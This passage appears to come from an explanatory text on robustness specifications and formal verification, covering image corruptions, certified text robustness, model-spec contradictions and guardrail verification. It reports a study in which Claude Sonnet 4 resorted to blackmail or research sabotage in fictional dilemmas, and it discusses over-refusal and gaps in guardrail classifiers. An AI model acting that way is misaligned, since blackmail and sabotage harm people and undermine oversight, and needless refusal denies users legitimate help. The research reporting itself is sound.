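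Broad training data has helped less against attacks. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a network trained on about a billion images scored 19.0 against unforeseen attacks, compared with 13.4 for the same design with ordinary training. DINOv2, also trained on a very large collection, still failed on nearly three quarters of the attacked images. Both networks are several years old, and today's models may do better, but so far the evidence that scale narrows the gap is much stronger for random than for deliberate damage.

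### The held-out set is a finite list too

The held-out changes are also a list, and the next unexpected change may not be on it either. Geirhos and colleagues describe the space of possible distortions as unlimited, and Kang and colleagues state that their attacks provide no exhaustive guarantee.

The held-out changes come from the same few people and the same software as the listed ones, so testing on them probably overestimates how well a network will handle other changes. People usually defend this kind of test by comparing it to an opinion poll, which estimates what a whole country thinks after asking a thousand people. I think the comparison is only half right, because pollsters can choose people at random, but nobody can choose at random from everything that might happen to a photograph.

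The sample is also tiny, because its size is the number of changes, not the number of pictures. Even if a team had a large collection of changes, drew ten at random and found that the network passed all ten, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than 26% of the collection. To conclude that it fails on fewer than 5%, the team would need 59 passes in a row.

Mintun and colleagues' results show how much a few entries can matter. Without two of their ten new corruptions, the error would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, so both methods would have appeared to give almost no benefit. Publishing the result for each held-out change is therefore better than publishing a single average.

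A team learns more from failures than from passes, because one clear failure on a held-out change shows that robustness to the listed changes doesn't extend to everything people care about. Passing is some evidence that it does, but weak evidence.

A team can make the sample depend less on which changes it can think of. It can hold back all the photographs from one type of camera, as in the retina study, or from one winter or one city, because real photographs differ in ways that nobody has named. It can also ask people outside the project to propose changes. The team needs to replace the held-out set from time to time, because once developers train on a change to fix a failure, that change is on the list.

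### Watching the system in operation

Drivers will eventually meet changes that neither group contained. D'Amour and colleagues conclude from their medical examples that developers need to test and monitor models in settings that accurately represent how the models will be used.

The simplest monitor checks whether conditions are still within the specified ranges. If the proofs cover tilts of up to 5 degrees and light down to half the normal level, a tilt sensor and a light meter can detect when conditions leave those ranges, and the car can slow down. Norm balls are harder to monitor, because the car has no undisturbed photograph to compare with the camera's image.

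A monitor that tracks the network's internal values, like the one Cheng and colleagues proposed, may flag an unusual picture even if nobody has a name for what is wrong with it. It can also miss a dangerous picture that produces ordinary-looking values.

The car can sometimes also check its earlier answers. Its camera captures the same sign from 60 metres and again from 15, and if the network's two readings disagree, the car can save both pictures. An engineer who finds mud in many of them has found a candidate property to verify. This method misses signs that the network misreads the same way at both distances, so it works best alongside reports from drivers and occasional checks by people.

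### Wording the claim

D'Amour and colleagues borrow the idea of a *contract*, an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a test could show to be false. This is a good standard for robustness claims. Here are two descriptions of the same result for the road-sign reader, with invented numbers. The bad one is:

> Formal verification shows that our sign reader is 86% robust to lighting, camera angle and weather.

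A better one is:

> We checked version 4.2 of the network on 2,000 daylight photographs of German stop signs from camera model B. For 1,720 of them (86%), the verifier PyRAT proved that the network reports a sign that requires stopping when every pixel is multiplied by the same factor between 0.5 and 1. It proved the same for rotations of these 1,720 photographs by up to 5 degrees either way, with bilinear interpolation and black corners. The proofs do not cover both changes at once. We found counterexamples for 210 photographs, and 70 remain undecided. We tested eight other changes, including snow, mud and stickers, but proved nothing about them and did not train on them. The network misread 19% of these pictures, compared with 20% for an ordinary network. Mud was the worst of the eight, at 41%. On the two listed changes, at strengths where the ordinary network also misread 20%, our network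 misread 6%. In operation, the car measures the light and the camera's tilt, and slows down if either leaves the range above. It does not detect mud or stickers.

The first version calls one formula for dimming "lighting" and a rotation in the picture plane "camera angle", although changing the camera angle also changes perspective. It also implies that something was proved about weather. In fact, special training had reduced error by 14 points on the listed changes but by only one point on the held-out ones, which is clear evidence that the benefit barely extended beyond the list.

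Naming the verifier lets someone else repeat the proofs, which is worthwhile because verifiers have bugs. Naming the network's version matters because retraining the network to cope with mud could make it less tolerant of rotation. After retraining, the team would have to run the proofs again and could no longer use mud as a held-out change.

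## Choosing properties for text and language models

A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should give the same answer if a review contains a typing error or says "movie" instead of "film". But text can't be varied continuously like the brightness or rotation of a photograph, because no word lies 10% of the way from "film" to "movie". People who write robustness properties for text therefore list the permitted replacements, which works for spelling mistakes and synonyms but not for paraphrase.

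### Spelling mistakes and synonyms

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, defined a property for typing errors. Each letter may change into one particular neighbour on an American keyboard, and the classifier must keep its answer after up to three such changes. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951. A program can run the network on all of them, but the longest sentence in the test set has more than 1.4 million versions. The property also doesn't cover missing, doubled or swapped letters, which are common typing errors.

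For synonyms, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let every word change at once. If S(x, i) is the set of words allowed at position i of the text x, including the original word, the property is:

for every x′ with x′ᵢ in S(x, i) at every position i: class(f(x′)) = the correct class

The number of variants is the product of the sizes of these sets. A 20-word review with 5 choices for each word has 5^20 variants, about 95 trillion. Checking them at a million per second would take three years. Real reviews are longer, and those Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10^31 variants.

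### Covering every variant at once

Interval bounds avoid this enumeration. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. In "great film", "great" may become "fine" or "grand", and "film" may become "movie". If "great", "fine" and "grand" count 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and "film" and "movie" count 0 and −0.1, the lowest possible total is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so all six variants are positive. For the 20-word review, the same calculation requires looking up 100 numbers instead of checking 95 trillion sentences.

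A real network represents each word by a list of numbers, its *word vector*. Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value at each place in the list among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains all of the allowed words' vectors, and they then use interval bounds to track the box through the network. The box also contains points that belong to no word. If two synonyms have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box includes (1, 1), which might be close to a word with a different meaning. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to rearrange its word vectors so that the boxes fit more tightly.

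Their best network classified 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews correctly with a proof that no permitted replacement would change the answer. Computing the proofs took five seconds. The network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the same design with ordinary training.

For the typing property, Huang and colleagues take each version with one typo and stretch its difference from the original by a factor of three. The vector of any sentence with three typos is then exactly the average of three stretched points, so for the 26-letter sentence, 26 stretched points and the original enclose all 2,951 versions. A plain box would not suit this property, because it would include sentences in which every letter is wrong.

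The benefit was large on short passages from film reviews, with up to three typos in each:

| Training | Correct without typos | Correct on the worst typos a search found | Correct on every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On typos found by a search | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For provability | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The search made the second network look almost three times as robust as it was. One of the errors it missed was "sern" for "seen", which turned a negative verdict into a positive one.

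All these networks had only a few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were too loose to give any result on BERT, a much deeper language model.

### What a thesaurus gets wrong

A synonym property is only as good as its synonym lists. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database of English words, lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but in the sense of pressing someone to do something, so "I highly urge it" does not mean the same thing.

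Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements that one program had used WordNet to make in news items. 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% came from a different sense. The figures are approximate because software decided which sense each word had. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that the replacements made by several programs preserved the meaning.

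The property only requires the label to stay the same, so a substitution can change a sentence's meaning without making the property wrong. "I highly urge it" is odd English but still sounds like praise. But if a list included "chilly" as a substitute for "cool", "a cool film" could become a complaint. The property would then require a wrong answer, as happens when a norm ball is too large.

The seemingly simpler method of grouping words with similar meanings, and making the network treat each group as one word, can put opposites in the same group. Jia and colleagues tried linking each word to its neighbours, those to their neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that contained both "good" and "bad", because a chain of many small steps connected the two.

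*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate whether a change preserves the meaning, and accepting it if the average rating is at least 4 out of 5. A team could use this rule to vet a list of synonyms for its product, with a sentence beside each word to show which sense is meant. But people cannot rate 95 trillion combinations, and replacements that are acceptable individually can change the meaning when combined. For example, permitted changes turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

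### Paraphrase

Some properties must cover paraphrases as well as synonym substitutions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever someone asks, as several proposed laws would require. People might ask "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" These questions share few words, so no table of word replacements can turn one into another. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrase from their property.

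Casadio and colleagues represent each whole sentence by its embedding, a list of numbers. They use a computer to generate several altered or rephrased versions of a question, then draw a box around all their embeddings and rotate it to fit more closely. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. In their experiments, these boxes were easier to verify than norm balls around single sentences and contained more new sentences with the right meaning.

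The box still doesn't define the question, because almost all the points in it correspond to no sentence, and some may correspond to sentences that mean something else. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message asking whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. They recommend measuring how often this happens and publishing the figure with the verification results.

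*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve meaning, so a better description of paraphrase may not come soon.

### When the required answer has no formula

The classifiers above at least have a simple postcondition, since "positive" is one of two labels. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define a correct translation from English to Hindi mathematically. The output is a whole sentence, and many different sentences would be acceptable. Language models such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT make this worse because people use them for almost any task that involves text. Developers want the answers to be helpful and harmless. The second requirement looks easy to write:

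for every text x: harmless(f(x))

The precondition is complete, because it covers every possible input. But "harmless" has no formula, so a verifier has nothing to check.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on the security of language models is harder than the earlier work on images. With images, researchers could limit the change to 8/255 per pixel and count misclassifications. The limit was artificial, but it let them compare methods and sometimes prove results. With language models, a harmful output is harmful whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on the inputs to consider. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences while neither the goal nor the range of inputs is formally defined.

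Researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge has no specification of its own, like a stop-sign detector used inside a property. Rando and colleagues report that judges are less accurate than people, and that many count any answer except a refusal as harmful. A defence can also score almost perfectly by filtering answers in the same way as the judge. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it is useless.

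Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that the older problems only looked easier because they were artificial, and that researchers have now turned to the real ones. Another is that the new task is simpler in one respect, because an image classifier must say "cat" for cats and only for cats, while a language model must only avoid giving certain information. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what the model must never produce. They reply to a third objection, that newer models are harder to misuse, by saying that this is progress in typical cases but that most models still fail under determined attack.

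They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on smaller problems with exact definitions. One useful example is whether an agent has sent an email without permission, which is a matter of fact and doesn't require a judge to interpret wording. A bank could also require that its chatbot never print a 16-digit number that passes the Luhn check for card numbers. Nobody can currently prove this for a large model on every input, but an ordinary program can check each answer before the customer sees it. Someone choosing properties for a language model should look for requirements like these first, even though they cover only a small part of "harmless".

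### Behaviour documents as specifications

Developers describe other behavior they want from their models in ordinary language. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers use these documents in training. Each is in effect a long list of desired properties, so it can have the same faults as a formal list.

One fault is contradiction, which occurs between two properties (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) when some input lies in both X₁ and X₂ but no output lies in both Y₁ and Y₂. A computer can sometimes find such an input if the properties are formulas, but if they are written in ordinary prose, someone has to think of a situation where they conflict.

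Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, automated this search. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that forced a tradeoff between the two values in a pair. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

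Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Disagreement between models from different companies may only show that the companies want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All five answers were problematic in 0.7% of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all seem to violate the specification, there may be no answer that complies with it.

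Reading such cases turned up several kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction.** The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, any answer breaks one of these principles.
- **Vague terms.** Two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions took opposite sides. Both broke the rule to be objective, but it is unclear what an objective answer would be.
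- **Missing detail.** When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused. Some also suggested safe alternatives, which is clearly more useful, but the document gave no reason to prefer those answers.

The judges often disagreed about what the document required. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge accepted a home-school science course that left out evolution, because everything in it was true. Another rejected it because the omission was misleading.

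The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into these conflicts, since the requests were designed to cause them. Five models from one company could also share a training fault unrelated to the document. The individual examples are stronger evidence, because anyone can read the two principles and see whether they conflict.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

A document of principles cannot list every situation either, so its success depends on how well a model applies its principles to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal through wrongdoing, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests.

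They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought the rate to about 1%.

However, these training cases closely resembled the test, and training on them didn't improve the model's results on Anthropic's separate automated audit, which looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

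They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations lowered the test rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also had the best overall audit score of those they compared.

As with the held-out tests on images, good results on the listed cases were weak evidence about the others.

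A written list of principles was still an important part of the method that worked. Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice by going through the constitution section by section, and a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section better. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The comparison between 15% and 3% isolates the effect of giving reasons fairly well, but only on the original test. On the audit, the larger set of test-like cases did worse than the advice, even though it appears to have included reasons too, so variety or distance from the test may explain part of the difference. The experiments used mid-sized and small models, and the audit covers a finite set of failures, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. They don't treat a rate of zero on their tests as a guarantee.

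### What a recent proof covers

Formal guarantees for systems built on language models tend to cover a small part of the system. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examined *guardrail classifiers*, separate networks that screen text for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic messages.

Verifying a whole network of this kind was impractical, so Kezins and colleagues verified only its last step. The earlier layers turn a message into a list of numbers h. The last step computes a weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and flags the message as toxic if the result is high enough. They recorded h for 10,000 known toxic messages and drew boxes around the results. Because the last step is a single layer, interval bounds give the exact lowest sum in each box. If that sum is high enough, the classifier flags every point in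 the box.

None of the three classifiers passed, because every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. But Kezins and colleagues cannot turn such a point back into a message, so there may be no message that produces it. A box may also enclose harmless messages, in which case letting the point through could be correct. This probably happened with GPT-2, whose single box was poor at excluding harmless messages. Llama's single box had the opposite problem and contained only 23% of held-out toxic messages.

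They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clusters and calculated the probability that a point drawn from a cluster is flagged. At the threshold that best balanced missed messages against false alarms, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These guarantees hold only if toxic messages follow the fitted clusters. They concern the filter's last step and don't limit what a chatbot behind it might write.

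*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that formal verification is still limited to small networks and that most defences for language models, including common training methods, have no provable guarantees. It predicts that better bounds will eventually make it possible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The bank's rule about card numbers would be a candidate, since it already has a formula.
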